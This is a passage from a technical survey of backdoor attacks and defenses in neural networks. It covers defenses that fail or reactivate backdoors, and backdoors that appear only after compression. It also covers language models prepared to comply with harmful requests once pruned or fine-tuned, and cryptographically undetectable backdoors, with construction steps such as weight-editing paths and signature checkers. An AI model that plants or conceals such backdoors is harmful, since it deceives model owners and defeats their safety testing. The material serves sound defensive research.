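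Every step after the first depends on identifying the target, so this is not a blind defense. The cutoff for "far enough" also varies with the dataset. It was two standard deviations for CIFAR-10 but 3.5 for a dataset with 200 classes, where even a network without a backdoor had a class 2.45 deviations below the average.

The main tests used one target class, and an attacker could exploit that by using two. Suppose a backdoor on CIFAR-10 has two target classes with equally small shifts. Among ten classes, two equal values cannot lie more than two standard deviations below the average, however small they are. Neither class would cross the cutoff, so the method would miss the backdoor.

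With 5% of the training data, the method reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%, averaged over six attacks, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. Iwahana and colleagues describe their results as better than those of existing defenses, but on this test FT-SAM, a variant of fine-tuning that doesn't look for a target class, did slightly better, with 2.0% attack success and 92.9% accuracy. On traffic signs, however, attack success was 34% after FT-SAM, compared with 2.4% after their method and 0.1% after SAU, another retraining defense.

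### Testing the defense on a twin without a backdoor

Papers usually measure the harm done by such a defense as the accuracy a backdoored network loses. Xu and colleagues point out that this loss combines the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the defense would have on any network. The loss also depends on how well the attacker trained the network.

The proposed remedy, TARE, is named after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts. It trains a second model with the same recipe, training schedule and random seed but almost no poisoned images, then applies the same defense to it. The accuracy this second model loses is what an owner would lose by applying the defense to a model that was clean all along.

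Seven defenses against the BadNets patch reduced accuracy by an average of 2.34 points on backdoored networks and 1.98 points on their twins. The 0.36-point difference might be due to the backdoor, but its 95% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.98, so the true difference could be zero. The backdoored networks were already 2.06 points less accurate than their twins before any defense, so comparing only the accuracies after the defense gives a difference of 2.42 points. Xu and colleagues report both differences without choosing between them, because neither isolates the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. Both measure only accuracy, not whether the backdoor is gone.

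The loss from an individual defense can differ considerably between backdoored networks and their twins. With I-BAU, backdoored networks lost 3.85 points and twins lost 5.70. An owner who sees a 1% chance of a backdoor should therefore expect to lose about 0.99 × 5.70 + 0.01 × 3.85 = 5.68 points, not the 3.85 that a benchmark would report. The difference was reversed for plain fine-tuning, with losses of 1.01 points on backdoored networks and 0.13 on twins.

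The twin also revealed an error in how researchers had interpreted the benchmark's results. For three of its sixteen attacks, BackdoorBench trains the network for 100 passes through the data but delays the first reduction of the learning rate until the end. The original attacks used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes. The shortened runs leave the networks undertrained, so fine-tuning raises their accuracy, and researchers had cited such gains to claim that two published defenses do not reduce accuracy. For one of these attacks, three defenses related to fine-tuning raised the twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defenses lowered it by 0.78 points.

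The learning-rate schedule also affected removal. The same three defenses removed the BadNets patch backdoor in all 33 cases with the normal schedule, but in only 15 of 33 when the learning rate never fell.

Reported accuracy losses also depend on how much clean data the defender has, as the fine-pruning results in the previous section showed. One defense can appear to lose less than a tenth as much accuracy as another only because it used more clean data, so readers cannot compare losses across papers that omit the amount.

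### A backdoor that clean images do not reach

All these methods rely on clean images, altered or not, to disturb the backdoor or reveal it. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor that clean images almost never activate. The attacker needs no data and does no training, but edits a few weights in a finished image classifier:

1. Choose one neuron in the first layer and set its weights to zero outside the small region where the trigger will go.
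2. Make each trigger pixel as bright or as dark as possible, whichever increases the neuron's output.
3. Set the neuron's bias so that its output is a small positive number λ, for example 0.1, when the trigger is present.
4. Choose one neuron in each later layer, make it depend only on the chosen neuron before it, and amplify the signal. In the last layer, the signal raises the target class's score and lowers the others.

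For an image with pixel values x_n in the trigger region, the first neuron's output is

s = max(0, λ − Σ |w_n (x_n − δ_n)|)

where δ_n are the trigger's pixel values and w_n the neuron's weights. The output is positive only if the region almost exactly matches the trigger. Otherwise it is zero, and so is the output of every other neuron on the path. In ten combinations of network and dataset, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

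Cao and colleagues prove that fine-tuning cannot change the path's weights if none of the owner's images activates the path. The gradient argument from the previous section applies here because the backdoor is designed to meet its conditions exactly. False labels would not help, because they increase the error but the gradient multiplies that error by zero. SEAM's forgetting stage should therefore leave the path unchanged, although Cao and colleagues did not test SEAM among their six defenses.

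I-BAU was among them, and the attack survived it. Its inner step starts from unaltered clean images, where the path is inactive and the gradient contains no information about the trigger. The search could detect the path only if it first came close to the trigger by chance.

The main condition is realistic, since almost no clean test images activated the path. But the proof depends on details of training. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step even when their gradient is zero. With λ as small as 0.1, the first neuron is finely balanced, so uneven shrinkage of its weights and bias could switch it off.

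The guarantee covers fine-tuning and some forms of detection, but not pruning. The path's neurons are inactive on clean images, so fine-pruning should delete them early, and losing a single one would break the path. Cao and colleagues report that the attack also survived fine-pruning in experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the design.

Re-initializing the last layer would cut the link to the attacker's target class. But the amplified signal would still reach the new random weights, and clean training would not correct them because clean images don't activate that path. The network could then assign triggered images to another wrong class.

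Cao and colleagues worked with image classifiers and left text and transformers to future research. *DF-LoGiT*, the weight-editing attack from the previous section, has since planted a backdoor in an image transformer, and the backdoor survived fine-pruning.

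## Backdoors that return after a defense or are switched on by it

Researchers usually judge a defense by the original trigger's attack success rate right after the defense is applied. Even if that rate is near zero, the defense may only have suppressed the backdoor, which can then return. The trigger may also be one that does nothing in the delivered model and starts to work only after the owner compresses the model or trains it further.

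### Measuring what is left of a backdoor

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, proposed a measure of how much of a backdoor survives a defense, the backdoor existence coefficient. It compares a backdoored network A, the same network after a defense (D), and a clean network C:

1. In each layer of A, find the neurons that respond most to the trigger.
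2. Run triggered images through all three networks and record what those neurons do. Let S(D, A) be the similarity between the activations in D and A, and S(C, A) the similarity between C and A. The similarity is 1 if two networks arrange the images in the same pattern.
3. Rescale the result for each layer and average over all N layers:

coefficient = (1/N) Σ [S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [1 − S(C, A)]

The coefficient is 0 when the defended network resembles the backdoored one no more than a clean network does, and 1 when its neurons respond to the trigger just as they did before the defense. For example, if S(D, A) is 0.9 in some layer and S(C, A) is 0.4, that layer contributes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

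In most of the defended networks, the coefficient stayed high even though attack success had fallen almost to zero. It was especially high after FST, a defense that re-initializes the final classifier before fine-tuning. It was lower after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, and Zhu, Liang and Wu attribute this to the similarity between these defenses and adversarial training.

An owner can't use the coefficient to check a suspect model, because computing it requires the trigger and a clean network for comparison. A high value also doesn't prove that the backdoor could work again. After FST, the early layers may still respond to the trigger while the new classifier doesn't use their signal. Testing whether the backdoor is still usable requires an attempt to reactivate it.

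### Adjusting the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu did this by looking for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. The same change had to work on every image, and no pixel could change by more than 5% of its range. They planted seven backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and applied six defenses, each with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. Before any defense, the attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time on average. The table shows the average success rates after the defenses, first with the original trigger and then with the adjusted one.

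| Defense | Original trigger | Adjusted, attacker sees the weights | Adjusted, attacker can only query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD (fine-tuning with a teacher network) | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

Neural Cleanse's average is high because it left four of the seven backdoors unchanged. In the last column, the attacker sees only the network's scores and may send up to 10,000 queries per image.

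An attacker who cannot query the network at all can practice on other copies of it. Zhu, Liang and Wu treated copies of the backdoored network with three of the defenses, adjusted the trigger to beat them, and then tested it on networks treated with the other three. Under a different limit on the size of the change, average success ranged from 70% against FST to 99.5% against NAD. The FT-SAM results are probably a copying error, because they match the I-BAU results from the test with visible weights to the last digit for all seven backdoors.

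These numbers alone don't prove that the backdoors survived, because small changes to an image can also fool networks that never had a backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attack on clean networks as a control. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could see the weights, the attack succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean networks and 93.9% on defended ones. When the attacker could only query the network, it succeeded 57.0% of the time on clean networks and 59.9% on defended ones. Most of the apparent recovery on CIFAR-10 could therefore have happened without any backdoor.

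The difference from the control is clearer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attack succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean networks and 71.0% on defended ones, or 14.0% and 40.8% with queries only. Networks with a higher existence coefficient were also easier to attack in most cases. Part of the backdoor therefore seems to remain, though much less than the table suggests. Judging the defense requires separating what remains of the backdoor from a network's ordinary sensitivity to small input changes, which backdoor defenses aren't expected to remove entirely. The separation matters less to the network's owner, because the network gives the attacker's answer in both cases.

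### Retraining on a handful of poisoned images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a test that separates defended networks from clean ones much better. They briefly fine-tuned each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean network learns almost nothing about the trigger from so few examples, so a defended network that relearns the backdoor immediately must have kept part of it.

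They chose the number of poisoned images separately for each backdoor and kept it low, because a clean network shown more of them would start to learn the backdoor. For the BadNets patch they used five images, since ten would have been too many. The table averages their results over four backdoors.

| Network | Attack success before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.7% | 2.7% |
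| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF (reconstructs the trigger) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |

A single poisoned image was enough to restore the backdoor that blends a faint pattern into the picture. After FST, the backdoor's success rate was 0.8%, and retuning with that one image raised it to 99.9%. Retuning a clean network with the same image raised the rate from 0.9% to 8.1%.

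Exact purification, in the last row, fine-tunes the network on images that carry the real trigger but have their correct labels. No real owner could do this, so it serves only as a reference point. It remains effective, which shows that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor thoroughly if the defender knows the trigger.

The backdoor usually returned, but there were exceptions. In a larger network treated with I-BAU, the BadNets patch's success rate recovered to only 18%. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the original training data, the blended backdoor's success rate stayed below 1% after neuron pruning and retuning. An owner has no way to know whether a given model is one of these exceptions.

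Retuning requires control over some of the network's later training, which a remote attacker may not have. The danger is greatest for an owner who defends a model and then keeps training it on data that outsiders can influence. Min and colleagues also built an attack that doesn't change the weights. It adds a faint change, different for each triggered image, that is designed to imitate the effect of retuning. This raised attack success on defended networks by 66 points on average.

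The attack had almost no effect on clean networks, which Min and colleagues take as evidence that it revives the backdoor rather than fooling the network in an ordinary way. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because their first version fooled clean networks too, and they then added a penalty that trained the attack not to work on a network cleaned by exact purification. When the attacker prepared for one defense and the owner had used another, the average success rate was 32%.

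### How far a defense moves the network

To explain these results, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the defended network, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

At t = 1 the mixture is the defended network, and as t falls it turns back into the backdoored one. With the usual defenses, attack success had passed 20% by the time backdoored weights made up about half of the mixture. After exact purification, it was no more than 2% at that point and stayed low until backdoored weights made up over 80%.

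They think most defenses stop too early, at the first weights where the trigger no longer works, which are only a short way from the backdoored network. This is only suggestive, because retuning need not follow the straight line between two networks. But if they are right, a defense that pushes the network further along this line should also resist retuning, and they could test that prediction.

Their defense, path-aware minimization, does this by training against a version of the network that has slipped part of the way back:

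min over W of L(f(W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖; x), y)

At every step the method moves the current weights W a distance ρ toward the backdoored network, computes the gradient there, and applies it to W. The examples x are clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels y.

The prediction held. On CIFAR-10, average attack success was 2.2% after the defense and 4.6% after retuning, compared with 84% to 98% for the other practical defenses. On Tiny ImageNet, the average after retuning was 7.5%, with one backdoor at 14.3%. The defense lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 points on Tiny ImageNet.

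This is the best result against retuning so far, but the method needs a reconstructed trigger, so it is not a blind defense. Its success also depends on ρ. For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used a ρ of 0.5 against two of the backdoors and 0.9 against the other two, but an owner does not know which backdoor to expect. Against the blended backdoor, attack success after retuning was 33% with a ρ of 0.1 and 2.7% with a ρ of 0.5. They suggest raising ρ as long as clean accuracy stays above a chosen threshold, which an owner can do.

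### Backdoors that wait for compression

In the attacks described so far, the backdoor already worked in the delivered model and the defense failed to remove it. An attacker can also deliver a model in which the trigger does nothing until the owner activates the backdoor.

Owners often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it slightly, and pruning deletes weights that seem unimportant. Both are meant to leave the model's behavior nearly unchanged. But an attacker who knows roughly what the rounding or deletion will do can arrange the weights so that the backdoor appears only afterward. If f is the delivered model and g the compressed one, then in the notation of the first section

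f(x) = y and f(t(x)) = y, but g(x) = y and g(t(x)) = y*

The delivered model would pass even a test that used the real trigger.

Yang, Xu and colleagues tested such backdoors in image classifiers in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026). In one network, pruning half of the weights raised attack success from 0.4% to 99.99%. They then tested whether applying a defense before compression would help. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after both defense and compression. In the second version of the quantization backdoor, the attacker also uses a clean network as a teacher.

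| Defense before compression | Quantization | Quantization, with teacher | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 99.58% | 99.99% |
| Fine-pruning | 84.00% | 8.52% | 83.01% |
| NAD | 1.12% | 19.70% | 27.34% |
| I-BAU | 10.24% | 10.33% | 76.17% |
| Magnitude-based neuron pruning | 0.70% | 1.01% | 4.71% |
| Logit-margin repulsion | 0.47% | 0.14% | 1.54% |

Two further defenses designed for quantization backdoors kept those below 2% but left the pruning backdoor above 99%.

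Logit-margin repulsion, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, begins by guessing the attacker's target class. It trains a copy of the network to get clean images wrong and picks the class that the damaged network still favors. It then trains the original so that, on clean images from other classes, the target class scores at least 3 below the highest-scoring alternative. If z_c is the score of the target class and z_j that of another class, the penalty is

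max(0, z_c − max z_j + 3)

Compression or a trigger can still raise the target class's score, but if the margin is wide enough, the increase no longer changes the model's prediction. Finally, the method deletes the features whose links to the target class changed most, then fine-tunes the model briefly.

The results are strong, including on nine ordinary backdoors, where average attack success fell from 96.8% to 0.5%. They depend on guessing the target class correctly, which Yang and colleagues report the method did every time. But it always names exactly one class, so a backdoor with several targets might escape it, and a clean network would be treated for a class that nobody had attacked. Magnitude-based neuron pruning also appears to cover both kinds of backdoor, although Yang and colleagues claim that only their method does. In their table, pruning keeps attack success below 5% on all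 three compression backdoors and averages 3.4% on the ordinary ones.

### Language models that change after pruning or fine-tuning

Similar attacks exist for language models. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared models that behave normally until someone prunes them. The delivered model contains both a harmful behavior and a correction that hides it, and pruning mostly removes the correction. They tested the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

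Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) did the same for fine-tuning in *Watch your steps*. While preparing the model, they repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the harmful behavior would appear after fine-tuning. The user's data can be harmless.

The table shows how often some of these models complied with harmful requests. The last column gives the rate for an ordinary version of the same model after the same processing, since pruning and fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without any attack.

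| Model | Processing | Before | After | Ordinary model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wanda pruning, 50% | 2.0% | 92.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SparseGPT pruning, 50% | 2.0% | 36.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SparseGPT pruning, 50% | 9.3% | 86.7% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning on math | 3.1% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning on general instructions | 3.1% | 55.5% | 11.0% |

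Before pruning, the prepared Llama 3.1 model complied with 2.0% of harmful requests and the ordinary one with 7.3%, so a careful user comparing the two might have preferred the prepared model.

Other behaviors were harder to activate by fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared Microsoft's Phi-2 to mention McDonald's in its answers after fine-tuning. It did so 0.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 65.3% of the time after fine-tuning on math, but only 0.6% of the time after fine-tuning on general instructions, which taught it to answer normally. Models prepared to refuse harmless questions did so at most 25% of the time after fine-tuning. The researchers tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the preparation noticeably weakened some of them. The prepared Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.4% on a math benchmark, compared with 68.5% for the ordinary version.

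Most of these language models do not have a backdoor in the sense used so far, because after processing they misbehave on ordinary prompts without a trigger. The image classifiers misbehave only after compression and when the trigger is present. This difference determines how much an owner can learn from testing the model again.

### Treating a model that looked clean

A defense can activate a dormant backdoor in a model that looks clean, creating the problem it was supposed to prevent. In the hand-sanitizer analogy, washing a clean hand does no damage. Apart from some lost accuracy, that may still be true for a model that really is clean, but the owner knows only that the model looks clean. Xu and colleagues' method of testing a defense on a twin without a backdoor would not reveal this problem, because the twin has nothing to activate.

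Liu and colleagues' game scores the outcome as clean accuracy minus attack success. For the image classifier with the pruning backdoor, the score is 0.909 − 0.004 = 0.905 if the owner leaves the network alone and 0.817 − 1.000 = −0.183 after pruning. The game did not include the option of doing nothing, which would have been the better choice against this attacker.

It is less clear how far the problem extends to actual defenses. Fine-tuning on clean data, the simplest blind defense, did activate the backdoors in Gloaguen and colleagues' models. The evidence for pruning is less direct, because compression deletes individual weights whereas fine-pruning deletes whole neurons, and a backdoor built to respond to one might not respond to the other. None of these experiments used SEAM or I-BAU to activate a backdoor. An attacker who expected one of these defenses could presumably simulate it while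 preparing the model, as Gloaguen and colleagues did with fine-tuning, but this has not been demonstrated.

### Secret settings and repeated tests

Keeping the treatment secret or choosing its settings at random would give an owner little protection against the pruning attack if the owner chose among the standard methods. Egashira and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know the pruning method, the amount of pruning or the calibration text, and the attack usually worked anyway. It failed in some cases. With one form of SparseGPT, for example, the prepared Llama model complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for the ordinary model.

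The fine-tuning attack depends much more on the user's choices. With Gloaguen and colleagues' default settings, a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical questions inserted the advertisement in 43.6% of its answers. When they changed one setting at a time, the rate fell below 10% in six of nine cases, and doubling the learning rate reduced it to 0.6%. They call the attack robust, but these results are less favorable. Random settings would have protected many owners from this attack. However, the backdoor would have remained in the model, and the next round of fine-tuning might use settings that activate it. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of users also needs only some of them to choose the common defaults.

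A defense can also add randomness to the input. Zhu, Liang and Wu added random noise to every query to disrupt their search for an adjusted trigger. At the highest noise level they tested, clean accuracy dropped to about 67–70%, while the attack still succeeded 57–75% of the time.

Testing the model again after the last change to its weights takes little effort and is more useful. Any standard safety test would reveal a jump in compliance from 2% to 92%, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behavior emerges within a few hundred training steps. But the test has to cover the behavior that the backdoor produces. A user who fine-tunes a model on medicine and then checks only its medical answers may never notice that it has begun to refuse other questions or advertise a restaurant.

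If the test finds a problem, the owner can treat it directly. Egashira and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned model on general instructions, which did not reduce its compliance with harmful requests. When half of the training examples were refusals of such requests, compliance fell almost to zero within five training steps. This treatment works only if the owner knows what is wrong.

Testing a model again after quantizing or fine-tuning it will most likely not reveal a dormant backdoor that also needs a trigger, unless the owner knows the trigger. After quantization, the image classifier that Yang and colleagues attacked was still 91.6% accurate on clean images, while its trigger worked 99.7% of the time. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a language model to insert an advertisement after fine-tuning, but only when the prompt contains a certain keyword.

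## Undetectable backdoors that resist further training

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an owner limited to efficient tests can fail both to find an unknown trigger through many queries and to spot the backdoor by reading the weights. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The same researchers showed how a supplier can build a network that further training does not change at all, so an owner cannot assume that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor that testing missed.

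### A model that checks its input for a signature

A digital signature proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A signature scheme has three parts:

- Key generation produces a secret signing key and a public verification key.
- Signing turns a message and the signing key into a signature, which is a string of bits.
- Verification takes a message, a signature and the public key, and accepts or rejects.

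The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of cryptography relies on them.

The attacker starts with any finished classifier f and divides each input into three parts: the main content u, one bit y* for the attacker's chosen answer, and n bits σ that can hold a signature. The backdoored model is

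f′(u, y*, σ) = y* if σ is a valid signature of (u, y*), and f(u, y*, σ) otherwise.

In the loan classifier example, σ could occupy the last digits of the numbers on the application. The attacker sets y* to "approve", signs the application and writes the signature into those digits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, however long the application is.

On every input without a valid signature, f′ gives the same answer as f. A tester who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find such an input. Each signature is also valid for only one application. Someone who collects a thousand signed loan applications still cannot make another, whereas anyone who learns about the purple sunglasses can fool the face recognizer. Methods such as I-BAU therefore fail, because they search for a single change that works on every input and no such change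 exists.

### Hidden from queries and hidden in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two levels of undetectability by what the tester may see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester who can only query the model can tell it from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for a tester who has all the weights. In both cases the tester's advantage

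|Pr[tester answers "backdoored" on a backdoored model] − Pr[tester answers "backdoored" on a clean model]|

must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

The signature backdoor is black-box undetectable for every kind of model, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Even with the weights, nobody can efficiently find a triggered input. But the weights include a signature checker that runs alongside the original network, and an owner who recognized it would know the model has a backdoor.

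The white-box constructions are for much simpler networks with a single hidden layer. One uses random Fourier features, a method in which the hidden layer is random and training sets only the output weights. Each hidden neuron computes

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g and b are random, and the classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of these features. The attacker picks a secret key k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

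φ(x + k) ≈ −φ(x)

Every feature changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. The vectors g look like ordinary random vectors to anyone without k. Telling them apart would require efficiently solving problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

The other construction is for networks with ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, ·). It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along a secret direction with few nonzero entries.

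In both constructions, the attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An owner could therefore supply those numbers and demand a proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this option, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The option also helps only an owner who hired the supplier for computing power, because an owner who hired the supplier for expertise cannot prescribe the training.

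### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Fine-tuning repeatedly applies the step

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w)

where w is the list of weights, ℓ the loss, η the learning rate and ∇ℓ(w) the gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a loss ℓ if ∇ℓ(w) = 0, since every step then leaves the weights where they were. Their theorem is that anyone can convert any network N of depth d into a network N′ of depth d + 1 that gives the same answer to every input and is persistent for every loss. N′ is only about three times as large.

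To build N′, the attacker places three copies of N side by side, gives them the same input and adds a final neuron that takes a majority vote. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the copies' answers, each 0 or 1, the final neuron outputs 1 when

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

and 0 otherwise. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while all the others stay fixed, so the proof considers one weight at a time:

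1. A weight inside one copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two copies outvote it.
2. The final neuron multiplies each vote by 1. The copies always agree, so changing one of these multipliers to any value above −1/2 leaves the outcome the same.
3. The threshold of 3/2 can move anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the outcome.

Changing any single weight does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero on every input and for every loss computed from the output.

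### What the theorem covers

An owner could recognize a network like this because a single step of fine-tuning would leave every weight unchanged, and three identical copies are easy to notice.

The theorem also depends on a final neuron that jumps from 0 to 1. A network that ends in such a jump has a zero gradient almost everywhere even without the copies, which is why real classifiers output graded scores that training can improve. An owner could replace the jumps with smooth curves before training, and the theorem would no longer apply.

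A backdoor in which only the signature checker resists training is more worrying, because the rest of the network trains normally and nothing looks wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this property. None of the owner's training inputs carries a valid signature, so the checker rejects them all. If the checker ends in a ReLU or threshold neuron, the gradient with respect to its weights is then zero.

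The backdoor that Cao and colleagues hid in a path of inactive neurons resists fine-tuning for the same reason, but a clean image could activate that path by chance, whereas here that would require a forged signature. The argument is less complete than the theorem because it applies to the checker's own weights and not necessarily to the connection from the checker to the output. A defense such as FST, which re-initializes the final classifier, might cut that connection.

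The theorem does not cover pruning, added noise or distillation. Deleting one neuron in one copy is harmless, because the other two copies still form a majority. But matching neurons in the three copies have the same average activation, so a defender who prunes by activation would delete them one after another. The vote fails once two copies have changed. In the signature backdoor, a neuron that fires only for valid signatures is inactive on all clean data, so fine-pruning should remove it early. An attacker who expects this can reverse the signal, so that the neuron is active on ordinary inputs and inactive for a valid signature.

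The theorem's proof allows any one weight to change by up to 1.5, but noise added to every weight could alter two copies at once. A checker made of threshold neurons would probably tolerate small amounts of noise, since each neuron works correctly as long as its sum stays on the correct side of the threshold. Noise strong enough to break the checker might also damage the main network.

Distillation trains a new network to imitate the delivered one's answers. It should remove the signature backdoor if the new network starts from fresh weights and copies only outputs. The backdoor is undetectable because the delivered network gives the same answers as the clean classifier f on every input the owner can find. The new network therefore turns out as if it had imitated f, and it contains no information about the key. However, the owner has to pay for training the new network, and any other backdoor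 the supplier put in f may still carry over.

The same argument doesn't work for random Fourier features, where even the answers to ordinary inputs depend on vectors that contain the key. Retraining the output weights doesn't help, because adding the key k flips every feature, and that flips the answer whatever the weights are. Training the vectors g might help. If g·k moves by one half, adding k no longer flips that feature. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far their white-box backdoors can be made to survive such training. The next section covers the remedy they analyze in detail, which is averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input.

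### Random features in practice

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with two standard Python libraries. Their main test used 1,200 features, inputs with 64 coordinates, and a key that changes 10 of those coordinates. The backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of answers. A better choice of one parameter raised this to 99.8% or 99.9%, depending on how they drew the vectors g.

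None of their statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. They concluded that the tests were sensitive enough because the same tests raised no alarm on pairs of clean models, but that comparison measures false alarms, not sensitivity. They note that nobody has shown the underlying lattice problem to be hard at such small dimensions. They did not test whether the backdoor survives further training, although they say this would need only more experiments.

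In their control experiment, adding a random key instead of the real one still flipped about 49% of answers. An attacker without the real key could try five random keys and, if the attempts were independent, flip the answer at least once in more than 95% of cases. This fits a criticism in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the key holder in this construction. If so, removing the backdoor would do little to make the model safe.

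Bogdanov and colleagues propose a backdoor that does give its owner a large advantage. It applies to deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix A, reducing n numbers to m. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, and the later layers may neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The attacker chooses A together with a secret vector z for which Az is almost zero, so that

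A(x + z) ≈ Ax

The network then gives almost the same output for x and x + z, even though the two inputs are far apart. This could cause false matches in a system that compares images. The attacker cannot choose a target label, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

The backdoor is statistically undetectable. If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in telling a backdoored network from a clean one, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Reducing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a bound of about 0.1, so the backdoor is well hidden only when the compression is very strong. The guarantee that nobody without z can find comparable pairs still depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the searcher having limited computing power.

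The design implies that the backdoor can survive some further training. If the owner keeps A fixed and retrains only the later layers, Az stays close to zero, so those layers still receive nearly the same numbers for both inputs. Training A as well could remove the backdoor, but it would break a condition of the theorem.

### Sparse secrets in standard image classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, edit classifiers that someone else has already trained, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They change the fully connected layers at the end of the network. If w is the list of weights going into one neuron, the edited list is

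w + η + ξs

where η is random noise on every weight, s is a secret direction with few nonzero entries and ξ is a random number. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels and pushes the network's features along s. Each edited layer passes the signal on, and the last one turns it into the attacker's class.

The noise is added to hide s. Choudhary and colleagues prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise is as hard as sparse PCA. They tested three architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs).

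| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
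| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The accuracy losses weaken the claim of undetectability. The noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the full edit lowered the accuracy of the two convolutional networks by 5.9 to 9.1 points. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and in those six cases it would often distinguish the backdoored model from the noise-only one. This doesn't contradict the proof, which describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, but the guarantee describes these networks poorly. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so the attack is more convincing there. An owner who doesn't know how accurate the model was before the edit couldn't use this test.

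The proof also compares the backdoored model with a noisy one, rather than with one produced by ordinary training. An owner who could tell that someone had added noise might refuse the model, though this would mean refusing some harmless models too.

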